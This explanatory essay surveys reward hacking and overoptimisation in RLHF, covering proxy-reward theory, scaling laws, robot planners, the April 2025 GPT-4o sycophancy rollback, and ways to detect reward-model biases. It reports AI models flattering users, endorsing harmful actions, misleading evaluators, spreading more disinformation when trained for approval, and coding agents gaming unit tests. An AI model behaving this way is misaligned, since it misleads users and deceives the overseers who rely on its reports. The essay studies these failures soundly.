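Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner mentions only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because any plan that scores higher includes at least one more of the mentioned rooms, which makes up for skipping the kitchen. If the owner mentions only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two are worth twice as much. Roughly, the owner can leave things out as long as all of them together matter no more than any single thing the owner mentions.

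Even the first proxy is unsafe if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot cleans only the kitchen, for a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. If it instead never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on a random tenth of days, both rewards average 0.1, so the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls by nine-tenths. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can adjust their probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, apart from the useless case where one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't help. The result applies to language models because they produce responses with adjustable probabilities.

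If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this. The original condition allowed a list of just two policies, where any proxy that ranks one above the other must either agree with the true reward or contradict it. The corrected condition requires that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) don't all lie on one line.

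This is a demanding definition, as Skalse and colleagues admit. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only misranked policy is one that no optimiser would ever find, such as one where a dishwashing robot solves climate change but leaves the plates dirty. It also ignores the size of the loss. So the theorem rules out a guarantee for nearly every learned reward, but it doesn't predict how often optimisation will do harm, or how much.

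### Finding the turning point

To measure the harm, researchers need a way to vary how hard they optimise. The simplest is best-of-n selection, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It requires no training. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 raises expected quality from 0.743 to 0.844. With 20 draws, C appears a third of the time and is selected whenever it appears, which lowers expected quality to 0.734, slightly worse than without selection.

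Best-of-n has an exact KL divergence from the starting policy, as long as no two responses tie:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the fraction of the starting policy's responses that a given response outscores. For a single random draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n × u^(n−1), and the average logarithm of that density is the formula above. With natural logarithms, the KL is 1.4 for best-of-10, 5.9 for best-of-1,000, and only 10 for best-of-60,000.

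Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used best-of-n and reinforcement learning to trace the whole curve. Asking people to judge enough responses would have been too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models on the labels, optimised against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

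best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly it turns into a loss. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues fitted it to results up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL.

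Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so knowing a safe KL for one method is little help in choosing one for another. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward reached at any given KL. The penalty acted like early stopping, though they warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

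Some later methods train the policy directly on comparisons and have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. Lambert describes the same pattern as recurring in RLHF training, where the reward keeps rising after other evaluations have peaked.

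### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues could not find a neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and suits a given prompt with probability p. A developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K, meaning that the policy may move that far from its starting point. Then no method can raise the expected gold reward by more than

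σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The formula combines two limits, one from the number of comparisons and one from the KL budget. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The rewards are independent, so the comparisons carry no information about any other response, and the developer can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The KL budget sets a similar limit, because picking the best of n responses uses roughly log n of it.

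Collecting more comparisons has steeply diminishing returns. If p is 1 and K is large enough not to matter, the ceiling is about 4.45σ with 10,000 comparisons and 5.39σ with a million, a 21% increase for a hundred times as much labelling.

Aouad and colleagues advise letting the budget K grow like log(pM). Slower growth wastes information in the comparisons, and faster growth risks overoptimisation. A hundredfold increase in M would justify adding about 4.6 to K, which for best-of-n means drawing about a hundred times as many candidates. The theorem's formula levels off as K grows but does not decline, so the warning against a larger budget comes from the declines seen in experiments.

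Independence is the least realistic assumption. A reward model trained on a preference for one polite refusal will also favour others, and p accounts for this generalisation only roughly. Even so, the predicted pattern fits. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n achieved with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line. A curve in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and statistical tests distinguished it from the √(log M) curve only for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. When noise flipped about a third of the labels, the variation explained by √(log M) fell to around 95 or 96%.

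The gold reward in these experiments is again a model, this time with 70 billion parameters, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences for future work. This matters for unstated objectives because a gold model trained on human choices will have picked up some of people's tacit biases, and satisfying those biases counts as success in the experiments. Both sets of curves therefore measure what goes wrong when a small model imperfectly copies a large one, but not the gap between what people choose and what they want. Collecting more comparisons reduces the copying error without narrowing that gap.

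### A planner that searches too hard

The robot experiments by Bakshi and Bose avoid this problem because a simulator can measure whether a drawer is open. At every step, their planner simulates 256 possible sequences of 20 moves, generated by randomly varying what a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour would do. A reward model scores each sequence. The planner then averages the sequences, weighting each by exp(score/λ), and carries out the first move of the result. Here λ serves the same purpose as τ. Gentle search uses λ = 3 and hard search uses λ = 0.01.

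The reward models for two simulated walking robots, cheetah and hopper, learned from 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers. The reward models for a robot arm learned either from a noisy simulated teacher or from the two researchers, who judged pairs of clips without knowing which was better. The table gives the average true reward, with the share of successful runs in brackets.

| Task and source of labels | Imitation policy, no search | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search | True reward, hard search |
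|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Open a drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 (10/10) | 707 (18/20) | 504 (11/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
| Open a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 (10/10) | 851 (20/20) | 216 (0/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
| Slide a plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 (10/10) | 950 (20/20) | 436 (15/20) | 1,139 (10/10) |

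Harder search lowered the true reward in every row that used a learned reward. On hopper, the drop was partly due to the planner, which did badly even with the true reward because it planned only 20 moves ahead and the robot often fell over later than that. On the other tasks, hard search worked well with the true reward, so the learned reward must have caused the drop.

The human labels for the drawer produced the most accurate reward model in the study and the worst behaviour. The labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the person could decide, and the resulting model scored 97% on held-out pairs. Under hard search, the arm pulled at air about 10 cm short of the handle, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs.

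Bakshi and Bose trace this to 55 pairs that the person had marked "can't tell". With all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and dropping 55 pairs at random gave the same result. When the "can't tell" pairs were dropped instead, it never opened the drawer, even with the remaining pairs in their true order. The person had judged the easy comparisons almost perfectly, but the planner chooses among small variations on a single plan, so it needed the close comparisons. This failure differs from a tacit bias because the labels contained hardly any errors. The person wanted the hand to reach the handle, but the differences that affected this were too small to see in the clips.

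In the other cases too, a model's results on labelled data did not predict how well it scored the planner's candidates. The drawer model with 500 simulated labels scored 88% on held-out pairs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward across the planner's candidates. The hopper model looked much worse on its labelled data, with a correlation of 0.08 at each step, but reached 0.66 on the planner's candidates.

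A developer also can't rely on the proxy reward to keep rising while the true reward falls. It rose on the drawer task with simulated labels, where the arm moved to a corner of the workspace that the data had never covered and the model rated highly. With human labels, and on the plate task, the proxy reward for what the robot actually did fell too. Bakshi and Bose think the planner kept choosing plans that scored well by chance and abandoning them a moment later.

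Increasing the number of labels to 2,000 comparisons made hard search safe for the drawer but not for the plate. Collecting labels on the planner's own attempts helped more. When half of the 500 drawer labels came from those attempts, the average under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Bakshi and Bose also tried a cautious planner that first checks the reward model against a person's ranking of 100 pairs of candidates, then searches only as hard as the agreement justifies. When the person whose labels had trained the model did the ranking, the planner searched too hard and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other researcher did it, the planner barely searched and succeeded every time.

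The experiments were all simulations, with small reward models, two human labellers and mostly 10 or 20 runs per result. The exact numbers won't carry over to other robots, but the mismatch between held-out accuracy and usefulness is probably too large to be due to chance.

### When harder optimisation does no harm

An imperfect proxy can be perfectly safe to optimise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant doesn't change how responses are ranked, so best-of-n can't do systematic damage however large n is. Errors cause a decline in true reward only if they are concentrated in the responses that optimisation favours. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, when they call this kind of failure an inevitable consequence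 of compressing complicated human objectives into a simple score and then optimising it.

Random errors aren't, or not enough to matter. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. The expected gold reward then rises with the proxy, by a fraction

variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise)

of each increase. If the variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is really about 1 point better. The optimiser delivers half of what it appears to, but pushing harder never makes things worse. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore have come from errors of another kind.

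Gans proves that if the learned reward equals true quality, RLHF can't lower expected quality at any τ. Aouad and colleagues use a condition that is easier to meet in one of their proofs, where the proxy gives each response its average gold reward given all the comparisons. Any expected gain in the proxy is then an equal expected gain in the gold reward. But a developer could calculate this proxy only with the right model of how people choose, and a tacit bias missing from that model would break the guarantee.

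*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as best-of-n or a similar method optimises the proxy harder. The robots showed three of the patterns this allows. The walkers improved and then got worse, while performance on the drawer and plate tasks fell from the start. On a window-opening task, harder search helped throughout, raising the average from 295 without search to between 375 and 392. Random variations on the imitation policy's plan did little damage on that task, and the reward model ranked them well enough to more than offset that damage.

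Omitting an objective is also harmless if the optimiser leaves it unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when a robot can hold every unlisted attribute at its current level, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. They also show that people can keep a robot useful by regularly updating the list of attributes it optimises to cover whatever they now care about most, provided that the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than they can respond. Both remedies are harder to apply to tacit objectives, because somebody has to know what to hold constant or notice that it is getting worse.

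A proxy can be poor even if the gold reward never declines during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a reward model can rank responses accurately but score them so similarly that training hardly changes the policy. Developers use ensembles, pessimistic scoring and other penalties to try to delay the point at which the gold reward starts to fall. Stopping before that point is simpler, but finding it requires measuring the gold reward during training, and there is usually no such measurement for an objective that nobody has stated.

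## Has this happened in systems people use?

It has, and the clearest case is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what went wrong. OpenAI had told its models in writing not to flatter users, but it had just begun training them on a kind of user feedback that sometimes rewards flattery.

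### The April 2025 update

OpenAI publishes a rulebook for its models called the Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as an attempt to make intended behaviour explicit. The edition in force at the time, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of 11 April, has a rule headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under this rule, the facts in an answer shouldn't change because the user has hinted at an opinion, and a user who asks for criticism should get some. In one example, about a haiku on eating a McRib in a hotel room, an assistant breaks the rule if it praises the vivid details without mentioning that the poem ignores the usual pattern of five, seven and five syllables. The Spec also rules out white lies, such as assuring someone who cheated on a girlfriend that she will forgive them.

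In the longer of its two accounts, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that during reinforcement learning it scores each response with several reward signals, covering things like correctness, helpfulness, safety, consistency with the Model Spec, and whether users like the response. The April update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

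A modest change in weights can do this. In a made-up example, a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on users' ratings. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer loses by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If it has 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the scores on both signals are the same as before.

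OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the experts who test each new model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI went with the trial users' approval over the testers' concerns. The trial was a poor way to settle the matter because it partly relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had just been added to the model's training.

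The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. Users soon posted examples, some of them disturbing. In one, reported by *Bloomberg* and retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

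In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second explanation was more careful. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that several of them together may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its reward signals or a comparison of models trained with and without the users' ratings. The claim that the ratings contributed therefore rests on the judgement of people who could see the training, which is decent evidence but weaker than an experiment.

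Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and block a launch over personality problems even when user trials went well. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that its next major model, GPT-5, was substantially less sycophantic. An outside test partly supported this. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes 30 simulated conversations in which another language model plays an impressionable user with odd ideas. GPT-5 came first with a safety score of 87 out of 100, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 came last with 22.4, but GPT-5 was also the judge, which is a reason to discount its first place.

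When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer, Anthropic's Claude models were also regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed users' delusions, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores don't describe the assistants of late 2026.

Users complained that GPT-5, by contrast, was colder than GPT-4o, and OpenAI made it friendlier. So users' thumbs-up ratings, which don't show why someone liked a response, had probably reflected at least two preferences. People may well endorse their liking for a warm manner, which would make it a tacit value, but fewer would endorse a liking for being told they are right when they aren't.

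### How a mild preference for agreement grows

Researchers had anticipated this. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that several commercial assistants were sycophantic, and they looked for the cause in existing human-labelled comparisons. People were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. This finding didn't fully explain the sycophancy, because a slight bias in the labels doesn't obviously lead to a model that flatters people much of the time.

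Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, fill the gap. They consider a question in which the user has revealed a mistaken belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the mistake and those that correct it. Because RLHF reweights every answer by exp(reward/τ), dividing one group's total probability by the other's gives

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of exp(reward/τ) among agreeing answers) / (average of exp(reward/τ) among correcting answers)

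Suppose that 55% of annotators prefer an answer that agrees with a mistake to one that corrects it, and that the answers within each group are equally good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. Suppose also that before training, the language model agrees with the mistake 20% of the time, or at odds of 0.25.

| τ | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Answers that agree with the mistake |
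|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

Every row has the same annotators, and almost half of them prefer the correction. Their preference for agreement is only slight, but harder optimisation alone produces a model that nearly always agrees. The reward model here has learned the annotators' preference exactly, so errors in learning it do not contribute to this result.

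How often a model agrees with the mistake after training also depends on how often it did so before. A model that agreed once in a thousand answers before training would still agree less than 1% of the time at τ = 0.1. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect little amplification when a model is already confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes.

Counting which kind of answer wins more often can give the wrong prediction, because the reward depends on the log-odds of winning. Imagine one agreeing answer and ten equally likely corrections. The agreeing answer beats nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth is so well written that it beats the agreeing answer 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, yet its average advantage in reward is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ −0.09, so light optimisation would make the model agree less. Conversely, if a few agreeing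 answers score exceptionally well, hard optimisation will favour them even when corrections score better on average.

Balancing the data between opposing opinions doesn't help either. Annotators tend to prefer answers that agree with what the user seems to believe, so they can favour one side of a dispute for one user and the other side for another. A reward model can learn from both choices that agreement is good.

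To see how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion, or had the user challenge a first answer by asking whether the model was sure. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, so the corrections scored higher on most of them. The model that wrote the answers was told whether to agree or correct, so its answers may not resemble what it would say without those instructions.

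A second experiment tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. The researchers let a model answer freely and applied best-of-n selection. As n grew, the model agreed with users' mistakes more often on questions where the reward had favoured agreement and less often on the others, so optimisation amplified the reward's existing tilt rather than always increasing flattery.

Some annotators may favour answers that agree with the user because they seem kinder, even when the annotators don't share the user's belief. Others may hold the same mistaken belief and mark the correction down as wrong. If the second reason is important, the bias should be worst when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture. They don't apply this to ChatGPT, but the conjecture fits the April update well. OpenAI's hired annotators had mostly judged answers to other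 people's prompts, whereas a thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt and whose belief is in question.

### Being told you were right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a wider kind of sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. This can happen on questions with no answer to look up, such as whether a user was right to skip a friend's wedding. It can also involve disagreement. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the reply contradicts the user but is still pleasant to hear.

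Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models three sets of prompts and measured how often each model explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of the posts. In the third set, users described harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

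The headline result is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This appears to mean percentage points, because 49 is the average of 48, 51 and 47. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because of how the researchers selected the posts, so any model that sometimes disagreed with the forum would look somewhat sycophantic. For the first and third sets, the rates leave out replies that neither endorsed nor criticised the action. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful actions. The 47% endorsement rate for harmful actions such as forgery is therefore a share of the replies that took a position, not of all replies. The models tested were of the GPT-4o generation.

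The experiments on people matter more for reward learning, because they measured both what sycophancy did to users and how users rated it. Across three experiments, 2,405 Americans received replies that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour in a conflict. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the Reddit forum. In the third, they talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their past. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

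| Effect of an endorsing reply, in points | Imagined quarrel, varying the tone (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, varying the supposed author (801 people) | Own past conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

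Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. When they wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one.

Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which is good evidence that they didn't realize endorsement was influencing their ratings. They thought they were rewarding sound judgement, so if asked to explain their ratings, they would have given a respectable but wrong reason. Cheng and colleagues didn't ask whether people would disown this influence once they learned of it. Many probably would, since people usually ask for advice to get a view other than their own.

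One of the experiments varied the tone of the replies separately from their verdict, making some warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A developer could therefore give users the friendly manner they missed in GPT-5 without also endorsing whatever they have done. The result also suggests that making a sycophantic model sound more neutral wouldn't fix it. People trusted a reply less when they were told that an AI, rather than a human, had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

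The experiments had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of each gap comes from endorsement making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues explain that when they tried neutral replies, readers often took them as approval. The main outcomes are also intentions, and nobody checked whether the participants with real conflicts went on to apologise. Each participant rated one kind of reply instead of choosing between two, so the data resemble ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings more than the paired comparisons annotators usually make.

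Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone probably won't solve the problem, because a model that people trust and return to is good for business, as with feeds that rank posts by engagement. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its update is some evidence against this, but that update was flattering enough for users to notice and mock. The participants in these experiments mostly saw milder flattery, at about the same rate as in the leading commercial models, and thought it was good advice.

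### Training for approval

Models can also win approval for wrong answers without flattery. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) studied tasks in which the evaluators had no personal stake, such as questions about a long text and programming problems. The correct answers were known, so the researchers could compare human approval with the truth. After RLHF, evaluators working under time pressure approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were no more likely to be correct, and the evaluators accepted wrong ones more often. Their explicit objective was correctness, but their choices were driven by how convincing an answer looked in the few minutes they had. The models were weak by today's standards.

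In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) extended the idea to competition by training language models to win over an audience in simulated sales, elections and social media. They measured how the models' content changed.

| Setting | Gain with the audience | Change in false or misleading content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation |
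| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The falsehoods increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The GPT-4o update involved the same conflict between a written rule and a reward for being liked. But the audience here was a language model playing customers, voters and readers, so the study shows what happens when one model learns to please another. Real customers might be harder to fool, or they might reward different falsehoods, and they can return a product that doesn't match its description. The percentages are relative increases, so even after the largest one, false posts could be a small share of the total if few were false to begin with. Wen and colleagues' result is better evidence about people because they used human evaluators.

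### Cheating on automatic checks

Headlines about AI systems that cheat usually concern a different problem, in which a coding agent is rewarded when a program passes automatic tests and learns to pass them without doing the work. For example, it may write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares this to sycophancy, since unit tests stand in for working code much as user ratings stand in for helpful conversation. Both tests and ratings can give high scores to behaviour that nobody intended.

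The causes are different, though, because a unit test doesn't estimate anyone's preferences. When a test rewards a program that doesn't work, Shapira and colleagues would call this a specification failure, meaning that whoever wrote the test failed to separate good programs from bad ones. A programmer can correct the test without learning anything new about what people want. A reward model that scores agreement above truth may match its annotators' choices perfectly, and in that case there is no coding error to fix.

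Progress on one problem is therefore weak evidence of progress on the other. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the AI safety company Gray Swan reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model it tested. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model could score close to zero on this benchmark and still tell a user that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault.

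## How can the gap be detected?

A reward model that has learned the wrong reasons can still score well on held-out pairs, as the word counter did. Held-out accuracy also changes little when some training labels are wrong. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

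When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, the smaller of two reward models ranked more than 61% of the test pairs correctly, only 4.5 points worse than with no flips. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, a drop few developers would investigate. The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, shrank much faster. Flipping 16% of the labels halved it in the smaller model, and flipping 33% halved it in the larger one.

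Accuracy holds up because it only records which response scores higher. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B. After random flips in 30% of the labels, A's share of the recorded wins is

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's lead in reward falls from 2.2 to 0.66. With unlimited data, random flips wouldn't reverse any ranking until they reached half the labels. But when 30% of the labels in Wu's limited data were flipped, the smaller model ranked 20% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels.

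The reward depended more on response length as label noise increased. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% noise. At 50% noise, the labels carry no information, but the model still tended to score longer responses higher.

Wu also used these reward models for best-of-n selection with up to 64 responses per prompt, with the model trained on the original labels as the gold reward. At 50% corruption, selection did not improve the gold score, while the corrupted model's own score kept rising with n. That rise is not evidence of better responses, because keeping the highest of n scores raises the average even if the scores are random. An accuracy test would have caught this extreme case, since accuracy had fallen to chance. The risk is at lower corruption rates, especially if the errors fall on close calls. Flipping the 30% of pairs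 with the smallest margins changed the model's ranking on 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% when the pairs with the largest margins were flipped instead.

One of the more sensitive tests, a statistical comparison with a clean reward model, detected 20% corruption every time, but a developer who had a clean reward model would use that model instead.

A tacit bias is harder to detect than randomly flipped labels, because it affects the test labels as well as the training labels. Finding it requires examining what the choices, the reward model or the trained system actually favour.

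### Turning choices into written principles

Anthropic's constitutional AI method gives a language model a list of written principles and has it judge responses by them. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start instead from people's choices and look for a short list of principles that would reproduce them.

A language model first reads each pair and the human choice, then proposes rules that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies every remaining rule to every pair, and the algorithm ranks the rules by how many human choices they match minus how many they contradict. The top few become the constitution. As a check, a language model uses the constitution to label new pairs.

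Language models already share many of people's tastes, so a model might match their choices without using the constitution. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every choice in AlpacaEval, a set of human judgements on general requests. The language model agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one derived from just 65 pairs.

They also looked for biases by testing suspicious-looking rules on about 13,000 choices from three datasets. The rule "Select the response that provides a numbered list format" applied to only 12% of the AlpacaEval pairs, but matched people's choices in 73% of those. A rule favouring the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. A rule favouring neutrality over information matched 58% in PRISM and 41% in Chatbot Arena.

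Like the method Movva and colleagues used, this one needs only the comparisons, so outsiders can apply it to any public dataset. With both methods, a rule can match people's choices without having influenced them. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this and add that several different constitutions may fit the same choices equally well.

The standard settings also discard any rule that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs. This keeps the list general, but it would exclude rules such as one about dangerous drug combinations, which might matter a great deal in the few conversations where it applies.

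### Measuring the distance between rewards

Even a perfect description of the data doesn't show what the reward model learned from it. If researchers had the true reward, they could measure how far the learned reward is from it. Comparing their values directly doesn't work, because rewards that look very different can lead to the same behaviour, as in the airport lounge example.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that first removes differences of this kind, where a reward arrives early and is taken back later. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations:

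distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that rise and fall together, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Suppose flight prices vary with a standard deviation of $100, layovers vary independently with a standard deviation of 8 hours, and the booking assistant has learned a reward that depends only on price. On the traveller's scale, price contributes a standard deviation of 1 and layovers contribute 2. The correlation between the learned and true rewards is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, and the distance is 0.53. If every flight in the sample had the same layover, the distance would be zero. The result therefore depends heavily on which situations are sampled, and EPIC allows the sample to include situations that could not occur in training but might occur later.

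Researchers also disagree about which differences between reward functions to ignore. Distances like EPIC, as *STARC* (2023) defines them, distinguish between the two standby travellers, one of whom values getting a seat while the other values missing it. The distances that Skalse and Abate use treat the two as identical, which is correct only while the chance of a seat stays at 50%.

Reward distances compare reward functions without training a policy on each, which is the stated aim of *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). But outside simulations, developers don't have the true reward, so they can at best compare two learned rewards, perhaps fitted to different samples of choices. If both are meant to describe the same people, a large distance shows that at least one is wrong, but a small distance is less informative because both may have learned the same bias.

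### Searching for what a reward model likes

A developer can also look for the responses that a reward model scores highest and lowest, and ask whether people would agree. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for single-token answers in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. A token is a word or a fragment of one. They had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary had roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

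Two reward models from the same developer scored words very differently. One scored "LOVE" highest and slurs and words for violence lowest. The other scored "freedom" highest, and its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups, including "blacks" in one and "homosexuals" in the other.

Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with 1.8 million human votes from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. People ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it around 320th on average. This may only reflect the difference between voting on a website and answering a question in a chat. That explanation is less convincing for "Black people", which human voters ranked about 200th out of more than 7,000 items and the models ranked 6,591st.

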